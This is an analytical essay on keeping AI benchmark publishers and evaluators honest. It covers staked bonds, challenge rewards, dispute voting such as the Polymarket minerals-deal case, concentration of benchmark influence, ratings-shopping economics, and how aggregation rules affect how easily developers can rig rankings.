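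A breach is more likely to be proved if someone looks for it. The bond's terms can pay for that search by awarding part of the forfeited money to whoever proves the breach.

*Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (Li and Dahmani, 2023) describes such a reward in a protocol for training AI models. A client posts a training task, and competing participants commit to their finished models before the client releases the test data. Validators, who each have a stake that works like a bond, then score the models. The system accepts a reported score unless someone challenges it within a fixed period, so most scores need no second check.

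A challenger runs the scorer again and submits the result. If the challenge succeeds, the validator loses a share of its stake. The first successful challenger gets part of that share, typically half, and the rest goes to the participants who maintain the shared record and check the challenge. The method works only if the scorer always gives the same result, so clients must choose from a list of approved scoring rules rather than supply their own code.

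If a validator stakes $10,000 and loses half, the penalty is $5,000 and the challenger receives $2,500. A challenge with an 80% chance of success is then worth making if it costs less than $2,000.

That calculation assumes the challenger already suspects a particular score. Suppose one score in 100 is false and each check costs $50. Finding a false score then costs $5,000 on average, twice the reward, so nobody motivated by money would check at random. The problem gets worse as cheating becomes rarer, and when people stop checking, cheating becomes worthwhile again. A publisher can avoid this by paying an auditor to check a random sample, for a fixed fee that doesn't depend on finding a breach, and reserving the rewards for outsiders who notice something suspicious.

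#### Cheats who report themselves

In Li and Dahmani's protocol, one participant may be both a validator and a challenger. A validator that reports a false score can therefore challenge itself under a second name. It loses $5,000 and receives $2,500 back, so its net loss is $2,500. Only the first successful challenger is paid, but the validator knows about the false score before anyone else and can easily be first.

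A validator can make cheating profitable by reporting itself under a second name. Suppose a developer pays the validator $3,000 for a false score, and the validator expects someone to catch it. It would lose $2,000 overall if someone else reported it, but it makes $500 by reporting itself.

Li and Dahmani give a condition for the size of the stake. The chance of a successful challenge, multiplied by the amount the validator would lose, must at least equal its outside gain plus whatever it saved by not doing the work. For a $2 million gain, an 80% chance and a penalty of half the stake, the stake must be at least $5 million. This assumes the validator loses the whole penalty. If half the penalty can return to the validator, the minimum stake rises to $10 million.

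Identity checks on challengers would help, though a cheat can still ask a friend to file the report. Making the reward a small share of the penalty is more reliable. With a $2.5 million publisher's bond, a 10% reward is $250,000, enough to pay for a serious investigation. To allow for self-reporting, the publisher would need to raise its bond to only about $2.8 million, compared with $5 million if the reward were half the penalty. The rest of the penalty should go somewhere the publisher cannot benefit from it, such as a fund for re-testing the affected models.

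### Bonds on evaluation results

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, July 2025) applies the same idea to AI evaluation. Under this protocol, a developer posts a task that may combine several benchmarks. A team called a solver deposits a bond, runs the evaluation and publishes the result with a hash of its files. Anyone can then challenge any step. A separate verifier decides the dispute and also has a bond at stake, because others can challenge its ruling. The process continues until a result or ruling survives a full challenge period.

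Here, whoever runs the test posts the bond, which makes it closer to a publisher's bond than PeerBench's collateral for contributors is. The developer or competing solvers can set the amount for each task, so a simple evaluation need not carry the same bond as a long, ambiguous one.

Shi and Joo require the bond to exceed F/Pₑ, where F now means the cost of making a challenge and Pₑ is the estimated probability that the result contains an error. If a challenge costs $10,000 and the probability of an error is 10%, the bond must exceed $100,000. A challenge then pays for itself on average, assuming the challenger receives the whole bond.

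Their conclusion that no solver has a rational incentive to cheat does not follow, because the condition has no term for what the solver gains. A solver that receives $2 million for a false result and is certain to lose a $100,000 bond still makes $1.9 million. The condition makes it worthwhile for outsiders to look for errors, but a bond must also meet the earlier condition based on G to deter the solver. A publisher should calculate the bond required by each condition and use the larger figure.

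The proposal would also be hard to apply to a private benchmark, since challengers need to inspect the intermediate steps. They could inspect them after the publisher retires the tasks, or a few approved challengers could have earlier access. Shi and Joo accept that the protocol should handle only tasks whose errors people can realistically demonstrate, and they suggest subsidising challengers to check results that few outsiders would otherwise check. They report no trial of the system.

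### Who decides whether a breach occurred

A program can check whether a released file matches its hash. People must judge other disputes, and a bond gives each side a financial reason to influence the judges.

#### Penalties for disagreeing with the majority

Several proposals, including PeerBench and SIGIL, penalise reviewers who vote against the consensus. SIGIL is a system for vetting add-on instructions and tools for AI agents. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how its auditors deposit a stake and lose money if they vote against the consensus or if a later review overturns their vote.

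This discourages careless and corrupt votes as long as the majority is right. But suppose five honest reviewers examine a faulty task, and the fault is subtle enough that each has only a 30% chance of noticing it. The majority would pass the task 84% of the time. A reviewer who noticed the fault would be in the minority 65% of the time and would lose money for reporting it. A larger panel would be even more likely to pass the task, with a majority of 25 such reviewers doing so about 98% of the time.

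PeerBench adds to the pressure because reviewers can see one another's ratings, and their reputation depends on how closely their ratings follow the consensus. A reviewer who copies the first few ratings will usually do well. If reviewers had to commit to their ratings before seeing anyone else's, they could not copy, but they could still guess how the others would rate.

Shen and colleagues report that SIGIL's accuracy stayed stable when 20% to 40% of auditors colluded, and that honest auditing was the best long-run strategy in a 600-round simulation. They assume, however, that honest auditors hold most of the total reputation. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, describe a system in which software, AI models and human experts vote, with votes weighted by stake. They say it reaches correct decisions with up to 30% hostile participants, and they propose using it for a model leaderboard.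 Neither figure is very reassuring if honest reviewers tend to miss the same fault, or if a few people own most of the stake.

A fairer rule would penalise a reviewer only for specific misconduct, such as falsely claiming to have run a scorer. A reviewer who disagrees and gives reasons should lose nothing, and should receive a reward if a later check proves them right.

#### The minerals-deal vote on Polymarket

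In prediction markets, people with large stakes can settle disputes by vote. Polymarket uses a system called UMA to determine the outcomes of its bets. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a $750 bond. If someone disputes it, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, with one vote per token.

In March 2025, Polymarket ran a $7 million bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, reports that the market's estimated probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March. The bet then paid out as "yes", although there was no official agreement. Many users suspected that a large token holder had manipulated the UMA vote that settled the bet. Polymarket agreed that the bet had been settled too early, but it stood by the voting process and refused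 refunds.

Accounts of the large holder's role differ. CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* page describes a wallet that had gathered more than 1.3 million tokens to attack the market, and adds that nobody appeared to have made much money. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* states flatly that one holder with more than 25% of the tokens forced the result. Gensyn is developing a competing system, so it has an interest in presenting the case as a clear failure. Still, a quarter of the tokens can be enough, because a holder with that share casts half the votes if only half the tokens take part.

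The $750 bond could do little to prevent this. Even if a false proposal were certain to fail, the bond would deter only someone who stood to gain less than $750. A larger bond may not help either if a voter can also decide the dispute, since the voter can rule that no breach took place.

Later reporting suggests that the problem is wider than one bet. Bloomberg's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* found that nine anonymous wallets effectively controlled the outcome of the most contested bets. In April 2026 the system settled 230 disputed contracts with more than $1 billion in trading, up from 79 contracts six months earlier. A Wall Street Journal investigation, as reported by The Defiant (2026), found that at least 60% of active UMA voters could be linked to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result.

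These figures show how easily the people who judge a dispute can also profit from it. The equivalent for a benchmark would be a developer that bought votes in a dispute about its own score. The figures don't show how many disputes ended in the wrong outcome, and voters with a stake in the result are not always wrong or dishonest.

Li and Dahmani argue that buying control of such a system is often irrational, because the attack destroys the value of the tokens the attacker had to buy. They cite price falls of at least 25% after major security incidents and more than 90% after attacks on a system's core. An attacker that buys $4 million of tokens to gain $2 million would still make $1 million after a 25% fall, but would lose $1.6 million after a 90% fall. The minerals dispute evidently did not destroy UMA, which was settling far more Polymarket disputes a year later.

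#### Supermajorities and independent panels

Gensyn proposes that an AI model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt give the first answer, instead of people with money at stake. Voters could overturn that answer only with a supermajority. If the model is wrong a share ε of the time, Gensyn calculates that the best threshold is 1 − ε. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, 95% of the votes would have to go against its answer.

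This makes an answer very hard to overturn even when it is wrong, since anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can block a correction. Disputed answers are also more likely to be wrong than randomly sampled ones. If the model is wrong in 30% of disputed cases, the same formula gives a threshold of 70%, so blocking a correction takes more than 30% of the votes. Benchmark disputes often begin with a complaint that an automatic scorer made a mistake, so a rule that strongly favours another automatic decision seems risky.

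A small independent panel would probably suit a benchmark better. The publisher could name ten qualified people before the test and use a public random draw to choose three for each dispute. The three would follow the same rules on pay and conflicts of interest as an auditor, and would publish the reasons for their decision. Nobody could gain votes on the panel by buying tokens, but its members could still make mistakes or have hidden interests, so either side should be able to appeal once to a second panel.

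### Whether small publishers could afford one

A $2.5 million bond would exclude most university groups and small companies. Even a $10,000 bond would be about 40 times what Iterate.ai spent running models for its benchmark. If buyers and journalists trusted only bonded benchmarks, they might rely on large publishers, some of which have the strongest commercial ties to developers.

The formula requires a smaller bond for a little-known benchmark, because its publisher has less to gain from cheating. If a false ranking is worth $5,000 and the chance of proof is 80%, a $6,250 bond is enough. But if a ranking is worth $100 million to the publisher's largest shareholder, and the publisher would share in that gain, a $2.5 million bond is far too small. The publisher would need to review the amount with each new version, since a minor benchmark can become influential within months.

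Small publishers also have cheaper ways to provide security:

- **Delayed payment.** A sponsor can hold back part of the publisher's fee until the tasks are public and the period for challenges has ended. On a $200,000 contract, holding back a quarter creates a $50,000 bond without the publisher having to raise any money.
- **A guarantee.** An insurer can promise to pay if the publisher breaches the terms. At a premium of 2% a year, a $2.5 million guarantee would cost $50,000. The insurer must be able to recover its money from a publisher that cheats, or the publisher would risk only the premium.
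- **Better detection.** A publisher that releases its tasks soon after use lets everyone check them. This raises the chance of proof and lowers the bond it needs.

A developer could also offer to post the bond for a small publisher, but this would create a new conflict of interest. The publisher would depend on a company it ranks, and the developer could threaten to withdraw its support after a bad result.

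Delayed payment is probably the easiest place to start, because it needs only a clause in the contract the publisher and sponsor are already signing. But the sponsor should not decide whether to release the money, particularly if it is also a developer. Otherwise it could withhold the final payment to punish the publisher for an honest but unwelcome score.

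## Using competition among benchmark publishers

A bond costs a publisher money only after someone proves a breach, but competition can work without proof because readers who doubt one publisher can turn to another. Developers can also switch publishers, though, and may do so to get a higher score. Whether rivals discipline one another or compete to please developers depends mostly on who picks the publisher and who decides which results become public.

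### How concentrated benchmark influence is

Competition requires several publishers whose results people take seriously. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, studied how unevenly that attention is distributed. They used a registry of 248 benchmarks kept by the company Evidently AI to build a network of benchmarks, their authors and the authors' institutions, with 2,402 nodes and 4,559 links.

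The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to nearly 1 (one member has everything). It is 0.477 for the number of links per node. The average node has 3.8 links, so two nodes picked at random differ by about 3.6 links on average.

This figure shows who is connected to whom, not how much anyone relies on a benchmark. BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of tasks, ranks first with about 450 links, probably because its paper has hundreds of authors.

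To measure influence, Cebrian and colleagues gave each benchmark an "authority" score of

log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars),

where stars are bookmarks from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. They divided each score equally among the institutions behind the benchmark. They report that the top institution holds 31% of all authority and the top three hold 49%. By comparison, the most prolific developer produced 17% of the AI models in their sample.

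Influence is clearly unequal, but the study's concentration figures are too inconsistent to establish how unequal. The Gini coefficient for authority is 0.89 in the main text but 0.675 in a table of robustness checks. A chart of benchmarks by country shows 0.889, so the higher figure may describe countries. The paper also reports that the squares of all the institutions' shares add up to 0.042, which would mean that no institution holds more than about 20%. This contradicts the 31% figure.

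The registry also admits only benchmarks with public data and code, so the study provides little evidence about private tests such as SEAL. The researchers used a language model to identify the authors' affiliations, which adds some error. Google has more links than any other institution in the study, and its philanthropic arm, Google.org, helped fund the work. The researchers state that the funders had no role in it.

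They also simulated how benchmark use becomes concentrated. At each step, an evaluator either publishes a new benchmark or picks an existing one, usually a popular one. New benchmarks reduced concentration far more than penalties for overused ones did. The direction of this effect is plausible, but the reported threshold is hard to accept. They report that concentration collapses when evaluators publish a new benchmark in one of every 10,000 steps, but each run lasts only 10,000 steps, so that rate adds about one benchmark per run. The low concentration they report would require at least six benchmarks in use.

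### When rivals keep a publisher honest

Suppose four publishers test models A and B on coding. Three put B ahead, by 3, 4 and 5 points, and the fourth puts A ahead by 6. If each gap has a standard error of 2 points, the fourth result differs from the average of the others by 10 points, which is more than four times the standard error of that difference. Chance is unlikely to explain this, so readers know to question the fourth publisher.

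The fourth publisher may still be honest, but use another harness or test another kind of coding. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that benchmarks which seem to measure the same ability need not rank models the same way. The fourth publisher could even be the only one that is right, if the other three took their tasks from the same public code and A's developer had kept that code out of A's training data.

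Comparing benchmark publishers' results works best when the publishers test the same models, write their tasks independently and describe their methods well enough for readers to explain why the results differ. It also requires publishers that can test a model without the developer's consent. Epoch AI's own runs of o3 gave readers a second score to compare with OpenAI's, and OpenAI could not have removed it.

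### When developers pick the result

Suppose a developer orders tests from five publishers and reports only the best result. All five measure the same ability, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points. By the best-of-N formula, the highest of five results exceeds the true score by 1.16 standard deviations on average, or about 3.5 points. The developer has a five-in-six chance of reporting a higher score than an equally able rival that took only one test.

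All five publishers in this example are honest, and adding more of them makes the problem worse. With ten publishers, the average gain is 4.6 points.

Selection also rewards lenient publishers. If one of the five grades 3 points too generously, it will produce the highest score about half the time instead of a fifth. The developer will quote it more often and may hire it again. The stricter publishers lose attention without having done anything wrong, and they can regain it by grading more generously.

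### Certifiers whose customers are the firms they rate

Economists have studied this problem in markets where sellers pay a certifier to vouch for their products. Their results on competition are mixed and depend mainly on whether a seller can hide a bad rating.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, gives a reason to want competition. In the markets he analyses, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard, and it can still capture much of the gain from trade.

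A certifier can earn more by withholding information. Suppose products are worth between $0 and $100, with all values equally common, and only the sellers know what theirs are worth. A certifier that publishes exact values can earn at most $12.50 per seller on average, by charging $25, which only sellers of products worth over $50 will pay. Now suppose it certifies everyone who pays and reveals nothing else. If buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, every seller will pay up to the average value of $50 for a certificate. The certifier can then earn $50 per seller, four times as much as by publishing exact values.

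Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal all the information they have. Coarse results are common in practice. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which issue pass/fail labels, typically keep the exact test results confidential.

Unlike the sellers in this example, developers can improve their products. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let the seller choose the quality. In their model, the seller offers better quality with a certifier than without one, but not as good as if buyers could see the quality for themselves. A certifier that revealed nothing would remove the seller's incentive to offer better quality.

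Research on credit ratings is less favourable to competition. Bond issuers pay agencies to rate their bonds, and an issuer that dislikes a proposed rating can try another agency. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that agencies report honestly and still finds that published ratings are too high, because issuers choose which ones to publish. It concludes that more competition would make this worse.

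*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds agencies that may lie. In the 2010 version's model, an investment is good or bad with equal probability, and each agency receives an imperfect signal of which it is. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others understand the conflict of interest. An agency inflates its ratings when the extra fees are worth more than the business it expects to lose if investors find out.

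Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time and the investment is bad. A single agency gives it a favourable rating 20% of the time. With two agencies, the issuer gets at least one favourable rating 36% of the time and can publish just that one. A trusting investor would then buy, while a careful investor would infer that the missing rating was unfavourable and that the two ratings cancel out.

Bolton and colleagues prove three results that matter here:

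- If agencies are honest, one agency serves the market better than two, because the issuer has fewer chances to shop.
- Two honest agencies are better than one that inflates.
- Two agencies whose ratings the issuer must both buy are better than two it can choose between. In the example, both would wrongly favour the bad investment only 4% of the time.

The first result requires a large enough share of trusting investors, because ratings shopping fools only them. Competition could still help if it made agencies more honest, but its effect on honesty is unclear. A second agency lowers the fee each can charge for a good rating, which reduces the incentive to inflate ratings, but it also leaves each agency with less future business to protect. In a simple two-period version of the model, these effects cancel out and one agency remains better than two.

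Bolton and colleagues cite empirical work by Becker and Milbourn, who found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor.

### Which assumptions hold for AI benchmarks

| Assumption about certifiers | AI benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The rated firm pays | Sometimes: OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, and xAI paid Epoch to assess Grok 4. Other publishers pay their own costs |
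| The rated firm can hide a bad result | Often for unreleased models, seldom for released ones that anyone can test |
| Some readers take the result at face value | Almost certainly, though nobody seems to have measured how many |
| A false rating comes to light | Less reliably than in credit, where a default is a public event |
| Quality is fixed before the rating | No, because developers train towards the score |
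| Few firms can enter the market | No for publishing a benchmark, probably yes for getting leading developers to cite it |

The warning about shopping therefore applies most directly to the weeks before a model's release, when its developer controls access and chooses which scores to include in the launch announcement. It applies less to a publisher that pays for its own tests of released models and publishes all the results.

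The reputation argument is weaker for benchmarks than for bonds. Investors know which agency to blame when a highly rated bond defaults, but a customer who gets poor work from a highly ranked model may have given it a task unlike anything in the test. The failure is therefore weak evidence of whether the publisher was honest, and better evidence has to come from audits.

### Why publishers may invest too little in validity

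Esposito and Zhang argue that the market will produce too little good measurement even if nobody cheats. A valid benchmark helps researchers, regulators and customers who never pay for it. If V is the benchmark's value to society and C is the cost of investing in it, the best level of investment for society maximises V − C. The publisher instead chooses the level that maximises αV − C, where α is the share of the value that it can turn into income.

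Suppose a benchmark is worth 4√I million dollars to society if its publisher spends I million dollars on it. Society's net gain is largest when the publisher spends $4 million, which creates $8 million of value. A publisher that captures a quarter of the value would spend only $250,000 and create $2 million of value.

Esposito and Zhang prove that underinvestment follows if α is below 1. They assume this condition holds without estimating α, and they leave its size to future research. The assumption seems safe for a free public leaderboard. A firm that sells training data might earn much more from its benchmark through publicity, but those earnings would depend on how well known the benchmark is, not on whether it is valid.

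Their model has no competing publishers, and competition could raise or lower investment. Suppose one publisher captures 40% of a benchmark's value and would spend $640,000 in the example above. If four publishers split its readers, each might capture 10% and spend $40,000, for a total of $160,000. But if readers move to the most valid benchmark, a publisher can win its rivals' readers by spending more. This requires readers to know which benchmark is most valid, and when tasks are private, they mostly have to rely on auditors for that.

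The second part of the model covers how much developers would spend to influence a benchmark. Suppose a developer's AI model scores 20 points higher on coding than on writing. Moving 5% of the benchmark's weight from writing to coding raises its overall score by one point. If a point is worth $1 million in sales, the developer would pay up to that much for the change. If a point decides whether a regulator approves the AI model and is worth $50 million, the developer would pay up to $50 million.

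Here too, Esposito and Zhang's proof covers less than the conclusion might suggest. They assume that effort spent on influence can shift the weights, and prove that the incentive to seek influence then grows with the stakes and with how easily outsiders can sway the design. They also count the choice and retirement of tasks as forms of influence. They do not measure how much developers spend on influence, and they leave out rivals who might push in the opposite direction.

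### How many tasks it takes to change a ranking

A developer can also train on a benchmark's tasks without changing the benchmark itself. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of a benchmark's component tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. They treat the tests as voters and the models as candidates, so training on a test is like bribing a voter to rank one candidate first.

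The number of tests on which a model must improve to overtake the leader depends on how the publisher combines the results. Suppose a benchmark averages ten tests, and a model scores 60 while the leader scores 70. The model needs 100 more points in total to draw level. If it scores 30 and 40 on its two weakest tests, raising both to 100 adds 130 points, which is enough to take the lead.

Now suppose the publisher ranks 11 models on ten tests by mean win rate, the share of rivals a model beats, averaged across the tests. On every test, the developer's model beats five of its ten rivals and the leader beats nine. Training on one test raises the model's win rate on that test from 50% to 100% and lowers the leader's from 90% to 80%. That closes only 6 points of the 40-point gap in mean win rate, so the developer has to train on seven tests to overtake the leader.

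Gordienko and colleagues applied four rules to two real benchmarks. They used results for 22 models on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with 57 subjects, and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. Pairwise majority puts a model first if it does at least as well as each rival on half or more of the tests. The table shows how many tests the developer of a typical (median) model would have to train on:

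| Ranking rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Models close to the top need to train on far fewer subjects. On MMLU, three of the 22 models, including the one already in first place, could lead by mean score after training on at most five subjects. By mean win rate, only the existing leader could do so.

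Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, since they found exact answers for both benchmarks with standard software.

The counts assume that training on a test gives a perfect score on it without lowering scores on other tests. Real training usually achieves less, so a developer would probably need to train on more tests than the table shows. The comparison between rules is more useful than the counts.

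Mean win rate has its own weakness, because it depends on which other models are ranked. Suppose A beats B by 80 to 70 on one test and loses by 70 to 80 on another, so they tie. The publisher then adds model C, which scores 75 on the first test and 60 on the second. A now has an average win rate of 75% and B has 50%, although neither model's scores have changed. A publisher could choose C to favor A, or A's developer could submit it.

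HELM originally used mean win rate. In 2025 its new Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores, partly because of this dependence on the list of models. The change makes it harder for a publisher to influence the ranking by choosing which models to include, but easier for a developer to influence it through training. A publisher could report both rankings and investigate any model whose position differs widely between them.

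### Who sets the weights in a combined index

Most readers look at a combined index, such as the one from Artificial Analysis, rather than compare a dozen benchmarks themselves. The publisher of an index may not write any tasks, but it decides which benchmarks to include and how much weight to give each, so benchmark publishers compete for a place in the index.

Suppose two models have these scores:

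| | Coding | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 65 |

With equal weights, B leads 65 to 63.3. If coding counts for half and mathematics and writing for a quarter each, A leads 67.5 to 63.8. A leads whenever coding counts for more than about 38% and the other two split the rest equally.

An index publisher can report that threshold beside the ranking. Readers who care mostly about coding will then know to prefer A, and anyone who suspects favouritism can see how much the weights would have to change to alter the result. Publishing the separate scores lets readers apply their own weights.

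Equal weights are not neutral either. If models' scores range from 20 to 90 on one benchmark and from 85 to 90 on another, the first will almost entirely determine how the models rank. The index publisher can rescale the scores to give each benchmark a similar spread, but this magnifies small and possibly random differences on the second.

Adding publishers doesn't guarantee a better mix of benchmarks, because they may all measure the same things. Dave and colleagues modelled the 13 benchmarks in their simulation on the tests available in 2023. Together, the benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than the simulated customers did, and too little weight to communication early in a run and to safety later. The researchers estimated the customers' needs themselves, but real publishers could easily concentrate on coding in the same way, since code is relatively simple to score automatically.

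### Changing who chooses and who pays

**Reporting sets declared in advance.** A developer names the publishers and tests it will use before it sees any results, then publishes every result. In the example with five publishers, this removes the 3.5-point inflation, and the average of the five results has a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. Bolton and colleagues similarly recommend that credit-rating issuers pay before they learn the rating, and that every rating they order be made public. They note that upfront payment alone does not stop issuers from shopping for ratings. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, had agreed such payments with the three main agencies, but without the rule that every rating be made public.

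A developer can evade this remedy by running public tests in private and then declaring only the ones on which it did well. The remedy works better for private tests, because the publisher knows about every run and can list each order when it receives it. Bolton and colleagues add that agencies with guaranteed fees may put less work into accuracy, so someone still has to check their methods. Even so, this is probably the cheapest remedy and the easiest to adopt, since a few publishers could require it in their contracts.

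**Payment by users.** If the customers who rely on a ranking pay for it, the publisher has a reason to be accurate instead of generous. Skreta and Veldkamp find that having investors order ratings reduces the bias but could cause the market for information to collapse. This can happen, for example, if people use the information without paying. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and 1,000 companies would each gain $500 from it. The total gain is $500,000, so the test is worth running. But if only 300 companies pay $500 each because the others can get the ranking from them, the publisher collects $150,000 and cannot afford the test. It could restrict the results to subscribers, but then outsiders could no longer compare them with other publishers' results.

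**Random assignment of evaluators.** Developers pay into a common fund, and a public random draw decides which publisher tests each model. This makes it harder for developers to get a lenient publisher, just as randomly assigning auditors makes it harder for companies to get a lenient auditor. If one publisher in five scores models 3 points too high, a developer gains 0.6 points on average, instead of the 3 it would gain by choosing that publisher.

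Random assignment requires publishers to be interchangeable, and most are not. A developer assigned a medical test learns something different about its model than it would from a coding test. Several publishers would first have to run the same challenge class, with the same specification and separately written tasks. Random assignment also removes the reward for good work, because a careful publisher gets no more business than a careless one. The fund could limit the draw to publishers that pass regular audits.

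**Public funding.** Esposito and Zhang want governments to fund evaluation institutes modelled on bodies such as NIST, with legal protection from the companies whose systems they test. This would address both underinvestment and conflicts of interest. In their model, a grant that covers a share 1 − α of the publisher's costs would raise investment to the best level for society. If α were a quarter, the government would pay $3 million of the $4 million. Nobody knows α for a real benchmark, so the right size of the grant is a guess.

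Governments may also want domestic developers to rank well, and their priorities change. Esposito and Zhang mention that the 2023 US executive order, which included provisions on safety evaluations, has since been revoked. An endowment or a grant lasting several years would protect an institute better than an annual budget, but it would also make a poor institute harder to close. Several smaller grants would preserve some competition, unlike a single national institute.

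Developers, customers and universities can fund a benchmark together through a consortium, as the members of MLCommons do for MLPerf. If eight members split the cost equally, no single member can end the benchmark by withdrawing its money, and each has a reason to watch the others.

But the members may cooperate at everyone else's expense. If six of the eight do well on an old test, they can vote to keep it after it has stopped being useful, or set entry costs that a new company cannot afford. Giving customers and universities half the votes would help, provided they do not depend on the developers for funding. A consortium with a private test also has to keep the tasks secret from its own members, so it needs separate staff to write the tasks and run the scorer, and a rule that no member can instruct or dismiss those staff.
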